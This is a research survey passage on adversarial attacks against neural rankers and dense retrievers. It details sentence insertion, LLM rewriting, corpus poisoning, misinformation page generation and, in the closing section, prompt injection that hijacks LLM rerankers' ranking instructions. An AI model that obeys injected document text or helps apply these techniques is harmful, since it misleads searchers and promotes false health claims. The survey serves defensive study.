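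IDEM uses the surrogate to choose among its sentences but not to write them, so a poor surrogate should harm it less than it harms a trigger attack. Bigdeli and colleagues tested this in *EMPRA* by replacing a surrogate trained on the victim's answers with a ranker trained on other public data. The share of Easy-5 targets in the top ten fell from 81.3% to 43.4% for Brittle-BERT, from 30.6% to 2.7% for PAT, and from 87.4% to 65.3% for IDEM. IDEM lost the least of the three, but it still lost a quarter of its successes.

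An attack can raise a page's rank by inserting a fluent sentence that means almost nothing. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran IDEM on a web page about headaches for the query "treating tension headaches medication". IDEM inserted the sentence "This condition can be triggered by tension factors, including headaches with medications", and the page rose from rank 98 to rank 7.

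### EMPRA: moving a sentence's vector

EMPRA generates new text from the document's own sentences. It uses a sentence encoder to turn each sentence into a vector. Unlike words, vectors can be changed in small steps, so EMPRA moves each vector towards text that ranks well and then converts it back into words.

The texts that it moves towards are called anchors, and Bigdeli and colleagues use three of them: the query, the document that currently ranks first, and whichever sentence of that document is most similar to the one they are moving. If $e_t$ is the sentence's vector after $t$ steps and $a$ is the anchor's vector, each step computes

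$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla_{e}\cos(e_t, a),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

The gradient points in the direction that raises the cosine similarity with the anchor fastest. The clip function limits each component of the gradient to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, which keeps each step small. The experiments used 25 steps with $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01.

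The paper describes $\epsilon$ as the most any number in the vector may drift from its original value, which should preserve the sentence's meaning. But the formula limits only each step, not the total. A number can change by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per step, or 0.025 over 25 steps, which is two and a half times the stated limit of 0.01. In a vector of 768 numbers with a length of one, a typical entry is about 0.036, so a drift of 0.025 is not negligible.

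A second network turns the vector back into text by writing a sentence and repeatedly correcting it to match the vector. At each pass, the network receives the target vector, the vector of its current draft and the difference between them, then uses beam search to write a new draft whose vector should be closer to the target. EMPRA uses the text from the last of the 25 steps.

With a four-sentence passage and three anchors, EMPRA produces 12 texts. Each can go in five positions, which gives 60 candidate documents, compared with IDEM's 2,500. EMPRA makes up for having fewer candidates with better sentences, because they can draw on the top-ranked document, which IDEM never uses. EMPRA chooses among the candidates using IDEM's weighted sum, with α set to 0.5 and a generic public ranker.

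Bigdeli and colleagues therefore call EMPRA surrogate-agnostic, which is accurate for the writing step but less accurate for the headline result. In the abstract, they report that almost 96% of Easy-5 targets reached the top ten, but the ranker used for selection in that run was a surrogate trained on the victim's answers. With four generic rankers, the rates were between 74.3% and 85.2%, all below the 86.9% for simply adding the query.

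Surprisingly, the generic ranker that was best at ordinary search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 21.0, gave the weakest attack. The worst, at 16.6, searched less well than BM25 but still brought 84.4% of the targets into the top ten. Among these rankers, search performance didn't predict how well a ranker picked sentences that raised targets in the victim's ranking, though four rankers are a small sample.

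### AttChain: rewriting in rounds

A more direct method is to ask a large language model to rewrite the page so that it ranks higher. Bigdeli and colleagues included this as a baseline, in which GPT-4 rewrote the pages without using a ranker. It brought 65.0% of the Easy-5 targets and 28.7% of the Hard-5 targets into the top ten. IDEM with a generic ranker achieved almost the same, 65.3% and 29.1%, although it raised Easy-5 targets by more places on average (61.9 against 49.9).

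AttChain adds the victim's feedback to this recipe. The name is short for Attack-in-the-Chain, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through a problem in steps. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the writer was GPT-3.5 or the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each round has four steps:

1. The victim ranks the current version of the target document. AttChain samples 20 of the documents above it, and a document at rank $r$ has a chance proportional to $1/r^2$. The first result is thus four times as likely to come up as the second and 100 times as likely as the tenth.
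2. The language model reads the title and first three sentences of each sampled document and chooses five as anchors.
3. For each anchor, the language model writes a new version of the target document that borrows key phrases from that anchor. A formula sets how many words it may change.
4. The victim ranks the five new versions, and the best one goes into the next round.

The attack stops after five rounds. It tests five versions on the victim in each round, or 25 in total, which is the average that Liu and colleagues report.

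The number of words in step 3 depends on how far the document still has to climb:

$$\text{words} = \frac{\mathrm{Rank}(\text{current version}) - \mathrm{Rank}(\text{anchor})}{\mathrm{Rank}(\text{original})} \cdot \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the edit budget for the whole attack, 25 words. Suppose a page starts at rank 80 and its anchor is at rank 4. The formula allows 76/80 × 25, or about 24 words. If the page then climbs to rank 30 and the next anchor is at rank 2, the formula allows 28/80 × 25, or about 9 more words.

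That makes 33 words, over the budget of 25. The total is certain to stay within budget only if each round lifts the page at least as high as its anchor, since the gaps then can't add up to more than the original rank. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the total stays within budget, though Liu and colleagues state that the assignment keeps it there. The language model may also miscount the words it changes.

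Two experiments tested AttChain's design on web documents from MS MARCO. The "Hard" targets were the last five documents in a list of 100, so they started much closer to the top than the usual Hard-5 targets. Against a BERT reranker, AttChain with GPT-3.5 brought 39.1% of them into the top ten. The rate fell to 32.5% when every round changed the same number of words. It fell to 23.0%, slightly below the 23.6% for term spamming, when the top five documents took turns as anchors instead of the language model choosing them. The choice of anchor thus contributed more than varying the number of words changed. However, it is unclear from the description whether the variant with rotating anchors also tested fewer versions on the victim, which would lower its score too.

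Some of the reported gains don't fit the described set-up. The "Easy" targets are picked at random from ranks 30 to 60, so on average they start at rank 45 and can gain at most 44 places. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 44.5 on MS MARCO, even though about 5% of the targets stayed outside the top ten. Either the targets started lower than the paper states or the figure is wrong.

AttChain can also change a page's claims. The original headache page attributed headaches to overactivity of, or problems with, structures in the head. AttChain changed the cause to "strain or pressure and overactivity", and the page rose from rank 98 to rank 2. The new wording matches a query about tension headaches better, but it makes a different medical claim.

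Before AttChain, *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to mix edits of different sizes using reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions and learns from the rewards they bring. According to Bigdeli and colleagues, who call the method RL-MARA, each action changes a word, a phrase or a sentence, and a surrogate ranker guides the sequence of choices. Their *EMPRA* paper adds that the reward includes the text's fluency as judged with GPT-4, and that attacks of this kind score slightly higher than single methods but take much longer to run. Bigdeli and colleagues found no public code and too little detail to rebuild the method, so their comparisons include AttChain instead.

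### CRAFT: training a writer on ranking feedback

AttChain has to gather new feedback for every page. CRAFT, which Bigdeli and colleagues presented in *Led to Mislead* in May 2026, instead collects feedback once and uses it to train a language model. It works in three stages: it produces examples of successful sentences, trains the model to imitate them, and then trains it to distinguish them from near misses.

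The examples come from a search that resembles AttChain's but leaves the original text unchanged. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, receives the query, the target passage and the five highest-ranked passages. It proposes several sentences, and the attack tries each one at every sentence boundary in the target passage. The usual victim, the MiniLM cross-encoder, then ranks every version. If no version reaches the top ten, the language model receives the best sentences and tries to improve them, for at most five rounds.

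A sentence also must not answer or contain the query, since readers and filters would easily notice that. It must include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked passages. The paper's formal definition calls this requirement linguistic coherence, but it counts words related to the query, so it does more for relevance than for the flow of the text.

For each of 10,000 targets, Bigdeli and colleagues kept the best sentence this search found. These sentences brought 62.2% of the Easy-5 targets and 29.1% of the Hard-5 targets into the top ten. About 63% of the best sentences for Easy-5 were at the start of the passage, which adds some support to the view that this cross-encoder reacts most strongly to early text. The training set, called Diamond, contains only the 5,580 clearest successes, which are the Easy-5 targets that reached the top ten and the Hard-5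 targets that reached the top 50.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model sees the query $q$, the context passages $C_q$ and the target passage $d$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the successful sentence $s^*$ more probable:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(s^* \mid q, C_q, d)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. The fine-tuned model can write in one pass the kind of sentence that the search needed many trials to find. But it is trained only on successful sentences, so it gets no information about which features made them succeed.

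Direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies that contrast. The fine-tuned model writes several sentences for the same target, and the ranker places each version. The preferred sentence $s^+$ is the one that ranks highest within the top ten. The rejected sentence $s^-$ is the best of those that missed the top ten. If four sentences take a passage to ranks 4, 9, 12 and 60, the pair consists of the sentences that reached 4 and 12. The sentence at rank 60 would make too easy a comparison to teach the model much. Training then minimises

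$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(s^+ \mid q, C_q, d) - \log \pi_\theta(s^- \mid q, C_q, d)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. With $\beta$ = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the model finds both sentences equally probable and 0.10 when it finds the preferred one ten times as probable. (Standard DPO also compares both probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The formula in the paper leaves this out.)

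Bigdeli and colleagues measured what DPO adds by testing the models before and after it. They trained two, one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one on the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. The table gives the share of MS MARCO targets that reached the top ten:

| Training | Llama, Easy-5 | Llama, Hard-5 | QwQ, Easy-5 | QwQ, Hard-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 25.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 8.0% |
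| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 44.5% | 22.2% | 37.0% | 15.3% |

CRAFT's lead over earlier methods comes from its last stage, DPO. Without it, neither model does better than those methods on the same targets. IDEM brought 32.1% of the Easy-5 set into the top ten and EMPRA 43.5%, while AttChain brought in 12.2% of the Hard-5 set. The amount of training data also mattered, as the QwQ model trained on 40% of it brought only 11% of the Easy-5 targets into the top ten after both stages.

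The test queries on MS MARCO were not a random sample. The search had found Diamond examples for 875 of the 1,000 queries, and Bigdeli and colleagues trained on 800 of those. They tested on the other 200, which were the remaining 75 and the 125 for which the search had found no sentence good enough. Those 125 make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original 1,000 queries, so all the methods faced a harder test than usual.

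CRAFT moves much of the feedback into training, but it still uses a ranker at attack time to choose among the trained model's sentences.

### FSAP: writing a new document

Few-Shot Adversarial Prompting (FSAP) uses a language model to write a new page containing false information, instead of promoting an existing document. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such pages would rank above accurate ones. The prompt contains a few pages that human assessors have judged harmful, each shown with its query. The model imitates these examples, without being trained on them, to write a similar page for a new query.

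The method has two versions. One takes its examples from pages about the same query, so it works only where harmful pages on the topic already exist. The other takes them from unrelated queries, on the theory that tone and structure carry over between topics. Both use at most three examples. Neither uses a ranker to generate the text or requires access to the victim model.

The experiments used the health misinformation tracks that TREC ran in 2020 and 2021, whose topics ask whether a treatment works. After dropping topics that lacked either helpful or harmful pages, Bigdeli and colleagues had 22 topics from 2020 and 27 from 2021, with up to ten pages of each kind per topic. Their measure is the share of helpful pages that a generated page outranks. If $\tilde d$ is the generated page, $d_1^+, \dots, d_n^+$ are the helpful ones and $R$ is the ranker's score, then

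$$\text{help-defeat rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[R(q,\tilde d) > R(q, d_i^+)\big].$$

A page that beats eight of ten helpful pages scores 80%. The paper's formal goal, beating the best helpful page, is harder to meet. The experiment also ranks only the generated pages and at most 20 judged pages, so it doesn't show whether a search engine would retrieve a generated page from a full collection.

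With GPT-4o as the writer and examples from unrelated queries, the generated pages outranked about 90% of the helpful pages on average across four rankers. The examples explain little of this high rate, because a simpler baseline that gave GPT-4o only the topic and the position to argue for did as well or slightly better, reaching 99.2% for one ranker on the 2020 topics. A page written to address a query directly is highly relevant to it, whether or not it is true. The rankers were scoring relevance, so this failure is different from ranking an unrelated page highly because it contains a trigger.

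The examples helped more with avoiding detection. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag adversarial pages, 82.9% of the FSAP pages for the 2020 topics passed, compared with fewer than half of the pages from the simpler baseline. For the 2021 topics, 94.3% of the FSAP pages and 83.4% of the baseline pages passed. But GPT-4o had also written the pages, and a detector that uses a different model might judge them differently.

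A high rank also doesn't mean that a page carries the attacker's message. When a smaller open model based on DeepSeek-R1 wrote the pages, they outranked more than 94% of the helpful ones on the 2020 topics, but only 31.1% of the generated pages took the false position they were supposed to take. The help-defeat rate counts the rest as successes too, although an attacker would have gained nothing from them.

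### What each method keeps of the original page

| Method | What it generates | What guides it | What stays unchanged in the target document |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEM | One sentence of at most 12 words | The query and the document; then a coherence score and a surrogate ranker | All of the original text |
| EMPRA | A passage of text built from one of the document's sentences | The query and the top-ranked document; then a coherence score and a generic ranker | All of the original text |
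| RL-MARA | A mix of word, phrase and sentence edits | Rewards from a surrogate ranker and for fluency | No fixed part |
| AttChain | A rewritten document, in five rounds | Higher-ranked competitors and the victim's ranking of each draft | Whatever the language model leaves alone |
| CRAFT | One inserted sentence | Training on ranking feedback, and the five top-ranked passages; then a ranker's choice | All of the original text |
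| FSAP | A whole new document | Up to three examples of harmful pages | Does not apply: there is no target document |

Researchers disagree about how to classify AttChain. Liu and colleagues present the lack of a surrogate model as one of its advantages. In the *EMPRA* paper, Bigdeli and colleagues label it surrogate-aware because a real attacker could rarely test every draft on the victim and would need a stand-in. The algorithm only requires that some ranker order the drafts, so either description can fit, depending on whether that ranker is assumed to belong to the victim or the attacker.

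The last column of the table covers the payload, which is the page's own message. Bigdeli and colleagues measured how much of the original wording survives in its original order. The methods that insert text score 1.0 by design, and AttChain scores 0.9. On a measure of similarity in meaning, AttChain scored 0.7 for the Hard-5 passages, compared with 0.8 for EMPRA and CRAFT and 0.9 for IDEM. So AttChain changes the page more, but most of it survives.

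Even when an attack keeps all the original words, a sentence it inserts can contradict the surrounding text. The 2026 version of the *EMPRA* paper therefore adds a test of logical consistency. A language model trained to recognise inference judges whether the original document still follows from the edited one.

Studies disagree on whether spam filters catch AttChain or IDEM more often. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a spam detector based on query words flagged 38.2% of AttChain's documents at its strictest setting and 71.8% of IDEM's. Bigdeli and colleagues used the same kind of detector, and it flagged AttChain's texts more often than IDEM's. Document length could explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues edited long web documents, while Bigdeli and colleagues edited short passages, where 25 changed words make up a much larger share of the text.

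## How are dense retrievers and LLM rerankers attacked?

Most of the attacks in the last two sections target cross-encoders, where an inserted word can interact directly with the words of the query. A dense retriever usually computes a document's vector before the query arrives. At search time it only compares that vector with the query's vector, often by inner product. An attacker therefore has to move the vector of the whole document, and changing one or two words may hardly shift it.

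A passage also has to beat more competitors in a dense retriever. A reranker orders at most a thousand or so candidates, while a passage must outscore all but 19 of 8.8 million others to reach a dense retriever's top 20 on MS MARCO. But because a document's vector doesn't depend on the query, an attacker can use one passage whose vector is close to those of many queries at once, including queries the attacker has never seen.

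### Corpus poisoning

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built an attack on this property. Their attacker has white-box access to the retriever and a set of training queries, and plants new passages in the collection. The attack has four steps:

1. Encode the training queries and sort them into groups by k-means clustering, which places each vector in the group whose centre is nearest. Each group gets one planted passage.
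2. Start from a random passage in the collection. All the planted passages are 50 tokens long.
3. Pick a position at random, use the HotFlip gradient estimate to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep the best one if it raises the passage's average similarity to the group's queries.
4. Repeat step 3 up to 5,000 times.

If $Q$ is a group of queries, and $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the networks that encode queries and passages, the search looks for the passage

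$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(a') .$$

When a retriever scores passages by inner product, a passage's average similarity to a group of queries equals its similarity to their average vector, so an attacker targeting the whole group is optimising the passage towards the group's centre. For example, suppose three queries about passport renewal have the vectors (0.8, 0.6), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.7), which average (0.8, 0.5). A planted passage with the vector (0.9, 0.4) has similarities of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.82 to the three queries, or 0.92 on average. Its similarity to the average vector is 0.72 + 0.20, which is also 0.92.

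Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a test query if at least one planted passage appeared in the first 20 results. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without relevance labels, one passage succeeded on 84.2% of the Natural Questions queries, and ten passages succeeded on 98.1%. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were harder to attack. Fifty passages succeeded on 18.8% to 34.3% of queries against three such retrievers, ANCE and two versions of DPR. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever.

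The passages also worked in collections they were not made for. Fifty passages optimised against Contriever on Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of queries in FiQA, a set of finance questions, and on 69.6% in ArguAna, a set of debate arguments. Most planted passages are strings of unrelated words, which are of little use for spreading a message. Zhong and colleagues therefore fixed a conspiracy-theory sentence at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest. Ten such passages still succeeded on 59.6% of queries.

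Changing the retriever nearly always defeated the attack. Passages made for Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries against a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and on none against unrelated retrievers. The attack also failed against BM25, even when optimised for it directly. It produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, and none of them reached the results. ColBERT, which stores one vector per token instead of one per passage, was only partly resistant. Fifty passages succeeded on 11.5% of queries when each was 50 tokens long, and on 20.1% when each was 250 tokens long.

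### What the reproduction changed

The search is slow because each step tests many replacement tokens against a batch of queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) cut the time per passage on an Nvidia L40 GPU from about four hours to 15 minutes, mainly by comparing each candidate with the batch's average query vector instead of with every query.

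The table shows the top-20 success rates for 50 planted passages. "Published" is the figure Zhong and colleagues reported, "rerun" is a single run of their code, and "faster" is the new version, averaged over five runs.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: published | Rerun | Faster | MS MARCO: published | Rerun | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
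| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 34.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 19.5% |

The faster version does about as well as the original code, though its results vary more when it generates only one passage. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, the standard deviation over five runs was 19.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the original code.

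The published and rerun results differ most for the fine-tuned Contriever. Its published attack success rates were lower than the rerun's on both datasets for all three numbers of passages. With one passage on Natural Questions, the published rate was 0.5% and the rerun averaged 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspected a typo and received no reply when they asked, but one typo could not explain six low figures. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO therefore protects Contriever much less than the 2023 results suggested.

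The MS MARCO figures may also come from only 43 queries. All five rerun rates are multiples of 1/43 (for example, 41/43 is 95.3% and 2/43 is 4.7%). The TREC 2019 track has 43 judged queries on the same collection, so the runs probably used those instead of the 6,980 queries the paper lists. If so, one query changes a rate by 2.3 points.

The attack's success shows no steady trend with the retriever's age in Li and colleagues' table, although they conclude that the attack weakens against more advanced retrievers. On Natural Questions, both versions of DPR, which dates from 2020, resisted the attack better than the later ANCE and Contriever. The newest retriever they tried, Dragon+ from 2023, was still vulnerable to an attacker who had white-box access and knew the queries.

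The length of the passage vectors may explain more. An inner product grows with the length of the passage's vector, even if its direction doesn't change. In the passport example, a genuine answer to the second query might have the vector (1.0, 0.2) and score 1.04, beating the planted passage's 0.98. But if the attacker found a text with the vector (1.8, 0.8), twice as long as the planted passage's, it would score 1.96 and win. In one experiment, passages optimised against Contriever had vectors with an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. Against Dragon+, the optimised vectors were only 8% longer than normal ones. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hunch, since they compared only two retrievers. Cosine similarity would remove the advantage, because it divides by the length of each vector.

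### Retrievers built on large language models

Many recent dense retrievers use large language models as encoders. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests the white-box attack on six of these and on two older-style encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3. The table shows top-20 success rates for 50 planted passages. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from more than one page.

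| Retriever | Type | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Older-style encoder | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | Older-style encoder | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | LLM, general | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | LLM, general | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | LLM, general | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DIVER | LLM, for reasoning | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | LLM, for reasoning | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
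| ReasonIR | LLM, for reasoning | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The LLM-based retrievers are mostly harder to poison, but they differ widely, and Linq is nearly as vulnerable as BGE-M3 on HotpotQA. Training retrievers for difficult reasoning queries didn't consistently protect them. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose document vectors pointed in more similar directions were easier to poison (a correlation of 0.91), though this comparison covers only seven models because it excludes Contriever.

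GTE's zeros show only that one method, with 50-token passages, failed against it, and a stronger search might succeed. The study also tested the passages made for each retriever on the other seven, and every success rate was below 1%. Those results don't rule out a black-box attack that first trains a surrogate on the victim's results. The study didn't test that kind of attack because of the cost.

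An attacker who can get the victim's embeddings through a paid interface may not need a surrogate. The software framework *TROPT* (2026) includes a recipe that replaces gradients with random search, which tries changes and keeps those that help. *TROPT* tested it by planting ten passages, each with malicious content and an optimised trigger, in a collection of eight million. The passages reached the top results for 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter on the two retrievers. Because these queries all concern one topic, the ten passages had to match a much narrower range of queries than in the experiments on Natural Questions or MS MARCO.

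### Poisoning without known queries

An attacker rarely has a list of real user queries, so in their reproduction Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas also clustered the collection's own passages and optimised each planted passage towards the centre of a cluster. Against both versions of Contriever, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection (about one for ArguAna and six for FiQA) succeeded on more than 80% of queries in each dataset. The attack had little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

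Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, avoid the token-by-token search altogether. They first train a network to recover a passage's words from the vectors that the retriever computes for its tokens, which it does with about 99% accuracy. For each document they attack, they then train a second, small network to alter these token vectors. It minimises

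$$L = L_{MSE} - \min(L_{CE},\, 5) .$$

The first term is the distance between the original and altered vectors, and $L_{CE}$ is large when the recovered words differ from the original ones. The cap of 5 limits how much the attack can gain by changing the words at the expense of the distance. The resulting text is useless to a reader, but the retriever places it near the original document. The attacker needs white-box access but no queries.

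In their main test, Li, Lupart and colleagues took the document ranked first for a query and planted an altered copy. Their method needed about 120 seconds per document for the TREC 2019 queries, compared with 512 for the faster HotFlip code, and its text had a perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's. HotFlip put the planted document into the first ten results more often on all six datasets, although Li, Lupart and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in strength. On Natural Questions, HotFlip succeeded for 77.3% of queries and the new method for 49.0%. The new method did better on the TREC queries by their attack success rate measure, but this only requires the planted document to outrank the lowest-placed relevant document, and the 2019 queries have 95 relevant documents each on average.

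### MCARA and SentAttack: promoting a chosen page

Corpus poisoning doesn't help a business that wants its existing page to appear in the results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*. They first tried PRADA and PAT on a dense retriever and found them weaker than term spamming, so they designed MCARA (multi-view contrastive adversarial retrieval attack).

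MCARA first trains a surrogate model on the search system's results, much as PRADA does. MCARA's surrogate is a dense retriever, though, and its training also uses results for unrelated queries as easy negative examples.

The attacker then retrieves documents for the target query and sorts their vectors into five clusters for web documents, or ten for passages. Liu and colleagues call the centre of each cluster a "viewer". Each viewer stands for one topic among the documents that the system already retrieves. The target's nearest neighbours outside the results serve as "counter-viewers". A small network turns the target document's vector into several versions, one for each viewer. If $w_i$ is the version that belongs to viewer $v_i$, $U$ is the set of counter-viewers and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the inner product, the loss is

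$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(w_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(w_i, v_i)/\tau) + \sum_{u \in U} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(w_i, u)/\tau)} .$$

The loss falls as each version moves towards its viewer and away from the counter-viewers. In an invented example with $\tau$ = 0.1, as in the paper, a version has a similarity of 0.5 to its one viewer and of 0.6 and 0.4 to two counter-viewers. The fraction is then 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. If an edit raises the similarity to the viewer to 0.6 and lowers the similarity to the closer counter-viewer to 0.5, the fraction becomes 0.67 and the loss drops to 0.41.

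Another formula in the paper seems to contain a misprint. Liu and colleagues want the versions of the document to stay distinct, but the formula as printed rewards similarity.

MCARA otherwise resembles PRADA, with the same limits on the number of changed words. But it takes its synonyms from the retrieved documents and rejects any that raise the sentence's perplexity above 50.

In Liu and colleagues' system, the retriever passes its top 1,000 results to the reranker. They tested MCARA on passages that started outside that set. It brought in 83.1% of the "Easy" targets (ranks 1,000 to 2,000), 57.3% of the "Middle" targets (ranks 2,000 to 10,000) and 41.1% of the "Hard" targets (below rank 10,000). A variant that used one vector for the target document instead of several brought in fewer at every level (74.2%, 48.3% and 31.2%). On web documents of mixed difficulty, the attack succeeded 69.9%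 of the time with a surrogate model, close to the 71.1% with white-box access to the victim.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system returns only ten results per query. To get more training data, the attacker submits each returned document as a new query, so one original query yields ten documents in the first round and up to 100 more in the second. The attacker trains the surrogate model using the first ten as positive examples and takes difficult negative examples from the wider set.

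For the attack itself, SentAttack repeats this retrieval for the target query and clusters what it finds. It looks for documents that lie in a dense region of the vector space and far from any denser region, and takes the five best as "centroid documents". It joins the target document to each of them in turn, which gives five candidates. It then replaces words with synonyms to lower

$$\lambda \,\big\lVert \tilde f(\tilde d_i) - c_i \big\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\big(1 - \cos(\tilde f(\tilde d_i), \tilde f(q))\big),$$

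where $\tilde f$ is the surrogate, $\tilde d_i$ the joined text, $c_i$ the vector of its centroid document and $q$ the query. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, closeness to the query counts somewhat more than closeness to the centroid. A beam search keeps the three best versions at each step.

Wei and colleagues tested each half of the method separately. The table shows how often the attack brought web documents into the retriever's top ten results. Easy targets come from ranks 101 to 200, Middle from 201 to 1,000 and Hard from beyond 1,000.

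| Method | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |
| SentAttack, joining only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| SentAttack, both | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |

Joining the target to a relevant document does little by itself, perhaps because a dense retriever must represent both texts with a single vector, which may end up close to neither topic. But it gives the synonym search a better starting point, and combining the two helps most with targets that start lowest in the ranking.

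SentAttack's advantage over MCARA is harder to judge because SentAttack adds a whole document to the target, while MCARA changes at most 50 words. The figures for MCARA at these three levels, and for the other baselines, are also identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Wei and colleagues drew 300 random queries and Liu and colleagues drew 500, so rerunning the baselines would be unlikely to give the same results to the decimal. The baseline figures were probably copied, and the methods were probably tested on different queries.

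### Hiding a document

An attacker may also want to hide a document from the results. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can make small edits to a page, like a Wikipedia contributor or a forum commenter, but can't query the retriever or see its collection, and doesn't know what users will search for. The attacker has a language model write likely queries for the document and adds a few tokens to the end of the document. Using a surrogate retriever, the attack then alternates between two steps. It changes the added tokens to lower the document's similarity to the closest query, then changes the queries to raise their similarity to the document, so that the tokens are optimized against increasingly hard queries.

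Li and colleagues report that the same tokens reduce a document's visibility across several LLM-based retrievers. Planted passages, by contrast, hardly ever transfer between retrievers. This may be because a planted passage has to land in a particular region of the victim's vector space, while a hidden document only has to leave the region of its own topic.

### Prompt injection against LLM rerankers

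An LLM reranker reads its instructions and the candidate documents as one text, so it may treat part of a document as an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model, and can add the same text to any document. Qian and colleagues (2025) proposed two kinds of injected text. Objective hijacking replaces the model's task with an order to choose the document containing the injection. Criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines relevance so that this document fits it best. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the study in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*.

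Yin and colleagues tested three ranking schemes. The model chose the better of two documents in the pairwise scheme, chose the best of four in the setwise scheme, and wrote out a full ranking of four in the listwise scheme. Each test used up to 4,096 comparisons. The attacker added the text to a document that the model had not put first, and the attack succeeded if the model then put it first. This is stricter than the usual ASR condition of rising by one place. The table shows the success rates on TREC 2019 with the text at the end of the document. It omits objective hijacking in the listwise scheme because the original study had an error in that prompt.

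| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
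| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Larger models are generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions wherever these appear. The pattern is clearest for criteria hijacking, which requires the model to understand and apply a new definition. There are exceptions. Pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded 75.3% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B parameters), far more often than against the 1.7B and 8B versions.

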